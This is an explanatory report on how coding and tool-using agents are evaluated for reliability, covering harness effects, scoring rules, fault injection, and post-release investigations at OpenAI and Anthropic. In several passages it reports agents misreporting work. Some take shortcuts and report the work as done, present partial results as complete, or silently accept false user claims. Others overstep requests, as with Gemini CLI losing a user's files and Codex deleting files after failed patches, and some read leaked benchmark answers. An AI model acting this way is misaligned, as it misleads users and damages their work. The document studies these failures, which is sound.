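To measure how an agent program affects the score, a tester has to run the same model in different programs. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and program on repairs to computer systems, but each model ran in only one program. Scores within Claude Code ranged from 52.6% to 89.2%, a difference between two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Fable 5, in the same program. The results can't show how either model would have scored in a different program.

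In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 54 benchmarks, with three attempts at each task. They ran each model in two agent programs, Terminus-2, which works with models from any company, and the model developer's own program (Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI). After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, they found that the range of estimated effects was 5.2 times as wide for the models as for the programs.

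That ratio would have been smaller if the eight models had been similarly strong, but they included very small ones such as GPT-5-nano. The experiment also provides no comparison of Claude Code and Codex on the same model, because each ran only its own company's models. The researchers' reading of individual runs suggests one reason why the agent program affects the score. Claude Code and Codex let the model test and revise its work repeatedly, while Terminus-2 takes it through planning, execution and completion in a fixed order.

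Direct comparisons of agent programs on coding tasks mostly find small differences in success and large differences in token use. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that the same model's pass rate differed by 0 to 8 points between programs, and only the largest gap was clearly more than chance. The number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each program also tended to fail in its own way, whichever model it ran. OpenCode, for instance, often idled until time ran out. A stricter limit on time or tokens could therefore cause the programs that use more of either to solve fewer tasks.

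*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on 58 series of requests, in which each request started from the code left by the previous one. None of three larger agent programs raised any model's pass@1 above its score with mini-swe-agent, a deliberately small program. The larger program and mini-swe-agent had the same result on 67 to 90% of the series. With only 58 series, however, the test could easily miss a modest improvement. If two programs disagree on a fifth of the series, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.2/58), or about 6 percentage points.

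Some comparisons find much larger gaps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a gain of 14 to 16 points on SWE-bench Verified when Grok 4 ran in its developer's own program instead of SWE-agent. But public programs differ in many ways at once, and the paper acknowledges that such data don't show which part of the program caused the gain.

Part of a gap in scores can come from the adapter, the code that connects an agent program to a benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a comparison of five programs on one model, where scores spanned 27.4 points. One program scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. Shi and colleagues found a more extreme fault in four tasks from another benchmark. The adapter never triggered the events that the grading program was waiting for, so every run timed out whatever the agent did.

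Scores can also differ by chance. Runs with identical setups on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. *What Does a Harness Buy?* therefore compares the effect of changing the agent program with the effect of rerunning the same one. On its set of hard tasks, one program scored 14 points higher than mini-swe-agent with one model over two runs, but no program led consistently across models.

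*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) gives the clearest example of a large effect because it compares two versions of the same program. One version sent the model the full conversation. The other shortened old command outputs as the context window filled, and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With a window of only 20,480 tokens and eight minutes per attempt, the number of tasks solved rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. The same change also helped three other models without any adjustment.

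Most current products have far larger context windows, so they may not gain as much. The experiment also changed two things at once, output shortening and the response to stalled work. Still, the result resembles Anthropic's, where extra memory helped most on tasks in which the agent would otherwise run out of it. Similarly, a program that saves context should help most where context is scarce.

### How to count a run that breaks

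Anthropic counts a container killed for using too much memory as an infrastructure error, while Liu and colleagues count it as the agent's own failure. Both choices are reasonable, because an agent that can find out how much memory it has should not install more than will fit, but a brief spike above a limit with no margin is weak evidence about the agent's ability.

Liu and colleagues don't score a run that ends because a cloud machine disappears or the connection to the model keeps failing. They replace it with a new run and use that result, whatever it is. Wrong output and running out of memory or time count against the agent.

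Such replacements can be common. In the first version of *Accelerate Bench*, eight agents produced 768 scored runs, and another 349 runs broke because of outside problems, including 215 with the connection to the model. Some replacements continued the broken session with a new eight-hour limit. In one set of 91 continued sessions, ten took more than eight hours in total, longer than the rules normally allow.

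Gao and colleagues retry a run only if it breaks before the agent starts. Once the agent starts, the run counts, and it scores zero if the agent damages the test system so badly that the grading program can't run. Without this rule, an agent could get a retry by breaking the test system. The rule suits tasks in which agents repair servers, but it also penalizes an agent when the test system fails on its own partway through.

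#### A ranking that depends on the rule

Suppose two agents each make 100 runs under a tight memory limit. Agent P tends to install large libraries, and agent Q usually writes small programs.

| | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 60 | 66 |
| Ordinary failures | 20 | 32 |
| Killed for lack of memory | 20 | 2 |
| Score if killed runs count as failures | 60/100 = 60% | 66/100 = 66% |
| Score without killed runs | 60/80 = 75% | 66/98 = 67% |

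Q wins by 6 points if the tester counts killed runs as failures, but P wins by about 8 if the tester leaves them out. Leaving them out assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the others. Anthropic observed that most crashed runs were failing anyway, which suggests that this assumption can be too generous.

The tester could instead repeat the killed runs with more memory. If at least nine of P's 20 repeated runs succeed, P wins even if both of Q's succeed. If five or fewer of P's succeed, Q wins. The new scores would measure something different, though, because a user with a small machine would still see P fail.

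#### A real case

In *RSIBench-Infra* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 comes first or last depending on which tasks are counted. Seven agents tried to speed up the software that trains and runs AI models, and a task counted as a success if the agent raised the speed by more than 10%. Claude Opus 5.5 has results for only 10 of the 20 tasks, because safety errors from its API stopped the others. The researchers left out the ten tasks without results.

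| Treatment of the ten stopped tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | Place among seven agents |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published table | 8/10 = 80% | Tied for first |
| Counted as failures | 8/20 = 40% | Last |
| Counted as successes | 18/20 = 90% | First |

The published 80% is the model's score on the ten tasks it was able to attempt. The 40% figure may be more useful to a developer whose requests would trigger the same safety system. Neither figure allows a fair ranking against agents that attempted all 20 tasks, because the missing ten may have been easier or harder than the rest. Comparing all seven agents on only the ten tasks this model attempted would at least remove that difference.

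Liu and colleagues chose the opposite rule for the same model, Claude Opus 5.5. Its provider's safety system flagged 3 of its 32 runs as cybersecurity or biology and stopped them. The runs were on programs for graph calculations, astronomy and plasma physics. The model scored 59.4% with these runs counted as zero and 65.6% without them. It came second either way, behind Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 67.4% and well ahead of the next agent at 49.2%.

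These three failures also depended on the test set-up. Claude Code normally passes a flagged request to another Claude model and continues the session, but the researchers' system sent every request back to Opus 5.5, so the sessions ended. An ordinary user might have received a finished program. According to Liu and colleagues, the testing company Vals AI publishes scores that include the substitute model's results and scores that count those tasks as failures. Readers can use whichever matches their own set-up.

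## Measuring under faults, reworded requests and altered projects

Comparisons of test machines and agent programs use differences that already exist between set-ups. A tester can also create a difference by taking tasks the agent can solve, changing one condition that shouldn't matter, and comparing the success rate before and after. For example, the tester might make a tool time out, reword the request or rename functions in the project.

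Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks as written and 72 after someone rewords them. The agent may be sensitive to wording, or the new wording may have left out details that eight of the tasks needed. The comparison means little unless the tester can show that the rewording didn't change what each task requires.

In metamorphic testing, software testers check how a program's outputs for related inputs compare, so they don't need to know the right output for every input. For example, shuffling the input to a sorting program should not change the list it returns. *ReliabilityBench* (Aayush Gupta, 2026) applies this method to agents by comparing final states. Two requests to book a flight count as the same task if a correct response to either one leaves the same booking in the database, whatever steps the agent takes.

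### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, using two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and they used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors. Neither is a coding benchmark, though an agent may write code to answer a GAIA question. They did not test Claude Code or Codex.

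The study divides reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics. All of them run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | How similar the types of action are between runs |
| | Order of actions | How few changes turn one run's sequence into another's |
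| | Resources | How little cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with injected faults, relative to normal |
| | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats and names, relative to normal |
| | Prompts | Accuracy with reworded requests, relative to normal |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails |
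| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a broken rule |
| | Harm | How mild the worst violation is in tasks that have one |

For outcome consistency, the group runs each task five times. If p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, the score is

C = (2p − 1)², averaged over all tasks.

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. It scores 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. Robustness is a ratio:

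R = min(accuracy after the change / normal accuracy, 1).

An agent that falls from 80% to 72% has a robustness of 0.90. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. The group reports safety separately because including it in the average would hide rare but severe violations.

#### What the group changed

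GPT-4o wrote five reworded versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. A program changed names and formats in the environment. In τ-bench, for example, `flight_number` became `flightNumber` and 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM. Another program simulated faults by making tool calls fail with timeouts, server errors, usage limits and, occasionally, damaged results.

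There is good evidence that the environment changes in τ-bench don't alter the task. When the agent uses a new parameter name, the program translates it back before the call reaches the tool, and the benchmark checks the final database as usual.

The evidence for the reworded requests is weaker. The group instructed GPT-4o to preserve all information when rewording them, then filtered out formatting remnants and texts of fewer than ten characters. In one of the paper's examples, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version mentions France and asks about Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital. Some rewordings may therefore make tasks easier, and the results would then understate the agents' sensitivity to wording.

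#### Results

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it every time. In repeated runs, they tended to choose the same kinds of actions but in different orders, and their costs varied widely, especially on GAIA. The temperature was 0 wherever a model allowed it, so most of this variation must come from other sources, such as server load.

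Injected faults and changed formats did little damage to most models. Reworded requests did more damage, and affected some models much more than others. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the group's latest scores, lists prompt robustness scores between 0.76 and 0.96. Prompt robustness is the lowest of the three robustness scores for 13 of the 15 agents.

After each task, the group asked the agent how confident it was in its answer. Recent models were better at estimating their overall success rate. On GAIA, however, they were not noticeably better at telling which answers were wrong, which users need to know to decide what to check. Recent models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

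#### Corrections since the preprint

The tracker and the final paper differ from the group's preprint. The preprint covered models released up to January 2026, and the final paper adds GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four are noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

The preprint also calculated outcome consistency incorrectly, an error that four readers found independently. Its formula used a version of the variance that is 1.25 times too large for five runs, so any task with a differing result got a negative score, which the formula then raised to 0. A task with four successes and one failure therefore scored the same as one with three successes and two failures. If 23% of an agent's tasks have one differing result in five runs and the rest have none, the agent scores 0.77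 under the old formula and 0.85 under the new one.

The new formula scores erratic agents slightly too high, because five runs can agree by luck. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each task would score 0.2 on average instead of 0. Princeton says it wants to describe the runs it observed rather than estimate what would happen over many more.

The third correction blocked the ways agents could find GAIA's answers. A file containing the correct answer had been in a folder the agent could read, some file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and agents often went straight to websites that held copies of the answers. The group also added a missing component, without which the agent had failed every task with an Excel file. These changes could affect both accuracy and consistency, so GAIA scores from before and after them aren't directly comparable.

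### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from accuracy, because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable, but only when accuracy is nearly perfect.

The tracker's figures partly support each side. Accuracy and overall reliability correlate at about 0.92 across its 15 agents, so the more accurate agent is usually the more reliable one. Agents with the same accuracy also have similar overall reliability scores. Two at about 79% accuracy score 0.86 and 0.84, and two at about 50% score 0.80 and 0.77. But individual metrics can differ more. The two agents at 50% have outcome consistencies of 0.55 and 0.67, a difference that matters to anyone relying on an agent to repeat a task it has already completed once.

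Part of the correlation follows from the definitions. Suppose an agent reports its average success rate as its confidence on every task. Its Brier score is 0.75 if it solves half of its tasks and 0.91 if it solves 90%, although in both cases its confidence gives no indication of which tasks it will fail. On the tracker, predictability accounts for about three quarters of the gap in overall reliability between the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring agent.

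Outcome consistency also depends on accuracy, because an agent that almost always fails is consistent. The least accurate agent on the tracker solves 16.7% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, close to the 0.81 to 0.87 of the four most accurate agents. An agent that solves about half of its tasks has the lowest consistency, 0.55. This dependence on accuracy may partly explain the study's finding that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones.

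The score has other limitations. The average robustness on the tracker is already 0.93, so perfect robustness would raise the average overall score by only about 0.025. Capping the ratio at 1 also lowers the average score when results vary by chance. If a change has no real effect and the measured ratio is equally likely to be 0.95 or 1.05, the average score is 0.975. Such variation is likely with 26 tasks, because a single task that goes from always solved to never solved lowers the robustness of an agent with 80% accuracy by about 0.05.

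Comparing the two slopes is therefore weaker evidence that reliability lags behind accuracy, because a point of accuracy isn't equivalent to a hundredth of a reliability score. The reliability scores themselves are stronger evidence. An agent that scores 0.85 for outcome consistency gets differing results across five runs on roughly a quarter of tasks, and one that scores 0.84 for robustness loses about a sixth of its successes when requests are reworded. Each of these scores belongs to one of the three most reliable agents on the tracker.

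The robustness ratio can also hide changes, because it compares averages. If rewording the requests makes an agent fail ten tasks it previously passed and pass ten it previously failed, its robustness ratio is still 1.

### How often an agent meets an injected fault

The high scores for fault robustness probably owe something to a mild test. The program that injects the faults decides with a probability of 20% that a call will go wrong. According to the published pseudocode, it then retries the call itself up to three times, with chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%, before it reports anything to the agent. The agent therefore meets a fault in only

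0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls.

If a task takes ten calls, 81% of runs contain no fault that the agent can see (0.979^10). Even an agent that gave up whenever it saw a fault would keep 81% of its successes, and no agent on the tracker scores lower than that.

The faults are also mostly easy to recognize, because nine tenths of them are timeouts, server errors, usage limits and lost connections, which normally produce an error message. Incomplete, malformed or empty results make up the other tenth, or about 0.2% of all calls. The test therefore gives agents few chances to make the kind of mistake Gemini CLI made when it overlooked a failed command and lost a user's files.

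Gupta exposed agents to more faults. At the higher of two settings, 15 to 20% of tool calls went wrong, and the program that injected the faults did not retry those calls before returning a result to the agent. The tasks involved scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, not coding. Under these faults, the success rate of ReAct, a simple agent design that alternates between reasoning and acting, fell by 7.5%. The success rate of Reflexion, a design that also reflects on its failures, fell by 10%. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

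Rewording had a similar effect in Gupta's experiment. Success fell from 96.9% with the original requests to 88.1% with requests that included synonyms, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. Each figure comes from 160 runs of Gemini 2.0 Flash, but these covered only 20 tasks, with eight runs per task. The drop is 14 runs, so two badly reworded requests could have caused all of it. Both models in the experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are also old.

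#### Choosing where to put the fault

Later studies inject faults at particular system boundaries. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) alters tool servers' replies by inserting wrong content, delaying them or returning data that doesn't match the promised format. Its main conclusion is that scale does not make agents fault-tolerant. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) introduces faults into the messages between cooperating agents and compares matched runs.

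A tester also needs to know whether the planned fault happened. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) therefore records every fault when it occurs, in a file separate from the agent's trajectory. One fault sends a call to the wrong tool, and it counts only if that tool behaves differently from the intended one. Without such a record, a tester could mistake a run in which nothing went wrong for one in which the agent recovered.

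*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) fixes the model's proposed actions before any fault occurs, so it tests only the software that carries them out. An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Suppose an agent requests a new customer record, the database creates it, and the connection breaks before the confirmation arrives. A program that repeats the action creates a second record. If the model's proposals could vary, the tester would not know whether the model or the program had caused the duplicate. But with fixed proposals, the experiment can't show whether a model would notice and remove the duplicate.

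Injecting faults at random times may miss the moments when they do the most harm. Jarmak recommends using fault injection to test how agents recover, and points to Legolas, a tool for ordinary distributed software that uses the program's state to decide where to inject faults. Legolas found 20 previously unknown bugs in six mature systems. Jarmak expects the principle to carry over to agents, but does not expect the number of bugs to do so. For a coding agent, a timeout while reading a file is usually harmless, but a timeout halfway through a database change may leave the data inconsistent.

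### Tests built from users' complaints

To test coding agents under realistic conditions, *ABTest* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) starts from 400 user reports of failures in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI from July 2025 to January 2026. The researchers gave priority to reports that developers had confirmed or labelled as bugs.

From these reports, the researchers extracted 47 patterns of work, such as running a command, seeing it fail, correcting it and running it again. They also extracted 128 types of action, such as writing a result without overwriting an existing file. Pairing each pattern with each type of action gives 6,016 combinations. A language model kept the 647 that made sense and would leave visible evidence of a failure. It then turned each into one test case in a copy of Click, a Python library for building command-line programs.

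In the first case, the agent has to run some tests, create two report files, check them, delete one and confirm that the other still exists. In one recorded run, the agent deleted the file as instructed but then ran the tests again, which recreated it. The agent also tried to edit a test file that the instructions hadn't mentioned.

Because a case like this has no unchanged original to compare with, the researchers check whether the agent's actions match its instructions and whether its statements match what happened to the files. Every case starts with a fresh copy of the project, and the agent carries out all its steps in one session. Automatic checks flag suspicious runs, and two of the researchers review each flagged run by hand.

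They ran the 647 cases once in each of five combinations of agent program and model, 3,235 runs in all.

| Program and model | Flagged | Confirmed | Share confirmed | Confirmed as critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 277 | 166 | 59.9% | 18 |
| Codex, GPT-4o-mini | 334 | 95 | 28.4% | 8 |
| Claude Code, Claude 4.5 Haiku | 259 | 119 | 45.9% | 23 |
| Claude Code, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 376 | 87 | 23.1% | 22 |
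| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 327 | 175 | 53.5% | 63 |
| Total | 1,573 | 642 | 40.8% | 134 |

About one run in five had a confirmed anomaly. More than half of the anomalies, 368, were minor. In another 140, the agent failed to produce a required file or result. Gemini CLI had by far the largest number of critical anomalies, which often involved an agent going beyond what the user had asked for. All five models are small or old, chosen partly to keep the cost to about $2,100, so the counts are weak evidence about the strongest current agents.

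The counts are also a poor way to rank the models. In both Codex and Claude Code, the older model had more flagged runs but the newer one had more confirmed anomalies, so the ranking reverses after manual review. According to Dai and colleagues, the newer models tended to do too much, such as creating extra files, while the older ones tended to stop short or present a partial result as complete. The researchers also excluded runs that ended early, which may have removed some of the weaker models' failures.

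#### Whether the model or the program is at fault

Running two models in the same agent program can suggest whether an anomaly comes from the program or the model. In Codex, the two models had an anomaly of the same severity on the same case 28 times, compared with about 10 expected by chance if their anomalies were unrelated. In Claude Code, this happened 9 times, with about 6 expected. Codex may therefore have some weaknesses that don't depend on the model, though most anomalies in both programs were specific to one model. A match doesn't prove a fault in the program, because an unclear test case could also cause anomalies in both models.

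The researchers reran the cases that had produced critical anomalies, under the same conditions, and more than 90% of the anomalies recurred. This suggests that most of them depended on the case rather than on chance. But the first round could easily have missed intermittent anomalies. The design also does not fully support the paper's statement that differences between models persisted across repeated runs, because each model ran most cases only once.

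What counts as a failure is debatable in some cases. The type of action with the most confirmed anomalies, 19, gives the agent conflicting instructions about its output. The agent has to break one instruction to follow the other, unless it points out the conflict.

Even the source reports can be hard to interpret, as with the loss of files in Gemini CLI described earlier. Dai and colleagues treat the agent's statement that it had lost the files as unsupported, while the AI Incident Database concludes that the agent had overwritten all but one of them. A test based on the first reading would check for a false statement about a loss, and a test based on the second would count the files.

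### Altering the project itself

A tester can also change the project the agent works on. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) uses small repositories, each built to contain a correct solution, a shortcut that looks finished and a hidden check. In some scenarios, the user insists on something that the project's documentation contradicts. Fourteen combinations of model and agent program each attempted six scenarios, three times per scenario.

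In 12 runs, most combinations never took the shortcut and reported the work as done, while Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. By the formula for rare failures, a combination with no failures in 12 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to 22%. The agents differed more clearly when users made false claims. Claude Code never silently went along with the user, while Codex did so in all six replies. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in three of six replies in Gemini CLI and in all six in another program, OpenCode. The study concludes that the agent program contributes to the behaviour. Other evidence supports this, but a difference of three replies out of six could be chance.

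These scenarios change what the agent ought to do, so they test its judgement. To test whether an agent depends on irrelevant details, a tester has to change the code without changing its behaviour. Suppose a task asks the agent to repair a function that calculates prices. The tester renames some functions, reorders others and moves one to a different file, then makes three checks:

- The project's other tests give the same results as before.
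- The test for the bug still fails.
- The known repair, with the new names, still makes that test pass.

If all three hold, the tests can't distinguish the old project from the new one, so they can grade the agent on both.

An altered project can be harder to work on even if the program behaves as before. Renaming `total_price` to `x1`, for example, removes a clue to the code's purpose that both people and agents use. An equally meaningful name, such as `order_cost`, makes a fairer comparison. If the original project is public, the model may also have seen the repair in training and may not recognize the project under its new names. A drop in score may then reflect lost recall rather than sensitivity to the changes, and the score on the altered project is the better guide to how the agent will do on private code.

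### Known conditions and unknown ones

Tests drawn from past reports focus on conditions that have already harmed someone, but they miss whatever those reports leave out. Dai and colleagues excluded complaints about the companies' servers, so their method could not have covered the routing error of August 2025. The reports they used end in January 2026, before the idle-session bug appeared. They also used the same software environment in every case, so their tests would miss a fault that occurs only on another operating system.

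Random changes to requests, tool replies or projects can produce combinations that nobody has reported, and a covering array can spread them over many settings with few tests. But most random changes do no harm, so testing with them requires more accurate automatic checks. In ABTest, the checks flagged about 36% of the runs in which reviewers found no real anomaly. That was tolerable because one run in five had a real anomaly. If random changes caused a real failure in only 2% of runs, the same checks would raise about 350 false alarms in 1,000 runs and catch at most 20 real failures, and people would have to read every flagged run to tell them apart.

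A tester can avoid much of this work by making only changes that leave the correct result the same. The tester can then score every altered run with the original benchmark's tests or database check, without deciding again what counts as a failure. These checks cover only what they were written to test. If an agent repairs the function but also deletes an unrelated file, the tests may pass, and only a comparison of all the files before and after the run would reveal the deletion.

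## Finding and fixing these failures after release

In the autumn of 2025, more and more users complained that OpenAI's Codex had become worse. OpenAI saw no sign of a problem in its own use of the product or in its main metrics, so it had to look for causes in user reports, server records and new tests.

### OpenAI's Codex investigation

The complaints increased around September 15, when OpenAI launched the model GPT-5-Codex. In late October the company announced an investigation and gave a group of engineers a week to propose causes and confirm or reject them one by one. Tibo (2025) published the results on the Codex team's behalf on October 31, in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*.

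OpenAI first improved the `/feedback` command. Users could mark a result as good, bad or a bug and add a comment, and engineers could trace the conversation to the exact hardware that had run the model. The engineers sorted more than 100 reports a day.

The company also moved all its employees to the setup that customers use, and removed more than 60 feature flags, with 80 more to follow. A feature flag turns a piece of code on or off for some users without a new release, so two people with the same version of Codex could be running different code. Sixty independent flags allow 2^60 combinations, about a billion billion.

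The engineers then trained statistical models to relate hourly user retention (whether people keep using the product) to the conditions of their requests, including the AI model, Codex version, operating system, time of day, group of servers, hardware and subscription. Retention is only an indirect sign of quality. If older chips mostly serve people who are about to stop work for the day, the chips will seem to drive users away. OpenAI therefore also ran evaluations on each type of hardware. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and the retention analysis partly supported this.

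| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Slightly worse results on some older hardware | Removed the hardware |
| Worse performance with each further compaction in a session | Stopped making summaries of summaries, and added a warning |
| Files deleted and re-created after a failed patch | Planned limits on risky sequences of edits |
| Tasks retried with longer and longer time limits | Work on future models |
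| Answers that switched language mid-sentence | Fixed a sampling bug |

Codex normally edits a file by applying a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add. If the patch is incorrect, the program prompts the model to try again. In some reports, the model instead deleted the file and wrote a new one. The file is lost if the user interrupts the agent between these two steps or if the second step fails.

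The sampling bug was in code that restricts which tokens the model may choose. It produced token sequences that were unusual for the model, and in one example an English answer continued in Korean. Tibo says the bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. At that rate, a developer who runs 100 sessions has at most a 22% chance of encountering it.

Engineers spent much of the week ruling out possible causes. Evaluations of every version from 0.40 onward showed no decline, and neither web search nor two months of prompt changes had contributed to the problem. The engineers also reviewed more than 100 changes to the interface between Codex and the model, and compared the exact tokens sent by versions from several months. They found only two extra line breaks around the tool descriptions, which they judged harmless. Errors in setting the working folder had not become more common, and response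 times had improved.

OpenAI attributed the complaints to several small faults and to changes in behaviour over time, some of them encouraged by new features such as compaction. It found no single large cause. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how much each factor contributed. Its report also doesn't mention the library-path bug, which was in the released versions at the time.

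### What Anthropic promised, and what it has shown

The table groups the changes Anthropic announced after its two incidents. The first group followed the server faults of 2025, and the second followed the Claude Code changes of 2026.

| Year | Promise | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Tests for unexpected characters before deployment | Anthropic reported them as already in place |
| 2025 | Evaluations that better distinguish working servers from broken ones | Anthropic said it had developed some |
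| 2025 | Continuous evaluations on production systems | No results apparent |
| 2025 | Better tools for investigating user feedback without loss of privacy | Engineers traced submitted reports to request records in April 2026 |
| 2026 | More staff on the exact public version of Claude Code | None apparent |
| 2026 | Broad evaluations of every system prompt change, separately for each model | None apparent |
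| 2026 | Waiting periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might lower quality | None apparent |
| 2026 | More code repositories available to the automated review tool | Work had begun |

The second incident provides a little evidence about whether Anthropic kept its first set of promises. Anthropic took weeks to find faults in its servers in 2025, but in 2026 it could immediately confirm that they were working normally. Continuous evaluations should make this possible, though the company doesn't credit them for it. Such evaluations could have caught the 2026 changes only if they ran through Claude Code itself.

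The promise to evaluate every prompt change is the most clearly justified, because a broader set of evaluations did reveal the 3% drop, though only after release. Moving staff to the public version is less certain to help, because employees who tested that version still missed the idle-session bug.

Companies can usually find and fix failures much more easily when they produce errors. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), an entry on its status page, announced an increase in errors at 10:34 on November 27 and a fix at 10:40. "Degraded performance" here meant failed requests, which a server can count automatically, rather than worse answers.

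### Canary releases and gradual rollouts

In a canary release, a company releases a change to a small group of users first and compares them with everyone else. If the change raises the crash rate from 0.1% to 1% of sessions, the company can expect about ten crashes in 1,000 sessions instead of one, and will probably notice. If the change instead lowers the success rate from 80% to 77%, the company needs about 1,500 sessions from the group for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, even with unlimited data on the old version.

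The company also has to know which sessions succeeded. Users' sessions often lack the tests that a benchmark has, so the company must rely on signs such as retries, interruptions and complaints. Comparing users with and without a change is fair only if the company assigns the change at random, because people who volunteer for early versions may have different machines and harder tasks.

Anthropic's canary groups did not reveal its three server faults in 2025. A canary release misses any fault whose conditions don't occur in the group during the trial. A fault that depends on batch size may not appear on a lightly loaded server, and a half-hour trial can't include a session that has been idle for an hour. A release can also pass its trial and become harmful later, when someone changes another part of the system.

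A gradual rollout releases a new version to a larger share of users in steps, often with a waiting period, or soak period, before each increase. Suppose a product has a million sessions a day and a new version harms 1% of the sessions that run it. The company notices after 500 harmed sessions and needs another week to find the cause and withdraw the change.

| | Released to everyone | Held at 1% of sessions |
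|---|---|---|
| Harmed sessions per day | 10,000 | 100 |
| Time until the company notices | 72 minutes | 5 days |
| Harmed sessions in the following week | 70,000 | 700 |
| Total | 70,500 | 1,200 |

The gradual rollout takes much longer to reveal the fault, but it does far less harm while engineers look for the cause. This benefit disappears if the company raises the share before the five days are over. Gradual rollouts also give users different versions at the same time, so their reports can contradict one another. Engineers can sort them only if each report includes the version and feature flags.

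### Continuous evaluation on live systems

A continuous evaluation sends test requests every day through the same servers that handle users' requests. It can find faults that begin without a new release, such as those caused by a change in routing, but only if the test is sensitive enough.

Suppose a test sends 1,000 requests a day and eight of them (0.8%) go to the wrong server, the same share as at the start of Anthropic's routing error. The table compares a difficult benchmark with a test that a working server almost always passes.

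| | Difficult benchmark | Sensitive test |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on a working server | 20% | 0.1% |
| Failure rate on a wrong server | 50% | 50% |
| Expected failures per day without the fault | 200 | 1 |
| Expected failures per day with the fault | 202 | 5 |

The benchmark's failure count normally varies by about 13 from day to day, so two extra failures can't be distinguished from normal variation. With the sensitive test, an alarm set at five failures would go off on slightly more than half of the days with the fault and on about one in 270 days without it. The evaluations Anthropic has promised, which would better separate working servers from broken ones, may therefore matter more than running the old ones more often.

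The test requests also have to spread across the servers the way users' requests do. Anthropic's routing was sticky, so a test that always continued the same session could have stayed on a correct server all day. A live evaluation also can't reveal a fault on a user's own machine, however sensitive it is.

### Faults that disappear in the average

An overall failure rate can hide a severe fault if few users have it. Suppose a fault affects 1% of users and raises their failure rate from 10% to 50%:

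| Users | Sessions per day | Failure rate before | Failure rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the condition | 990,000 | 10% | 10% |
| With the condition | 10,000 | 10% | 50% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 10% | 10.4% |

With a million sessions, chance alone would move the overall rate by only about 0.03 percentage points. But the rate also changes for ordinary reasons, such as harder tasks on weekdays or an influx of beginners. If it usually lies between 9.5% and 10.5%, the company is unlikely to investigate a rate of 10.4%. When the company splits the results by condition, 100 sessions from the affected group would be enough to show the problem.

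Companies have the data for such splits. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions using a method designed to protect privacy, and estimated how often they succeeded. The study was about users' expertise, not faults, but in a dataset of that size, even a group containing 1% of the sessions would have about 4,000 to analyse.

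Splitting sessions by many conditions produces many false alarms. OpenAI's retention analysis used at least seven conditions. With 4 models, 10 versions, 3 operating systems, 24 hours, 5 groups of servers, 3 types of hardware and 4 subscriptions, there would be 172,800 combinations. A million sessions would average about six per combination. If each combination were tested with a 5% false-alarm rate, about 8,640 would look abnormal even if nothing was wrong.

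Splitting by one condition at a time gives only 53 groups and two or three false alarms. If the company investigates only groups that look abnormal in two separate weeks, it can expect about 0.13 false alarms (53 × 0.05²). OpenAI's evaluations of each type of hardware similarly checked a pattern in the retention data against a different kind of evidence. But splitting by one condition can miss a fault that occurs only under several conditions at once, and the company can't split by a condition that nobody recorded.

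### One team's logs of 6,852 sessions

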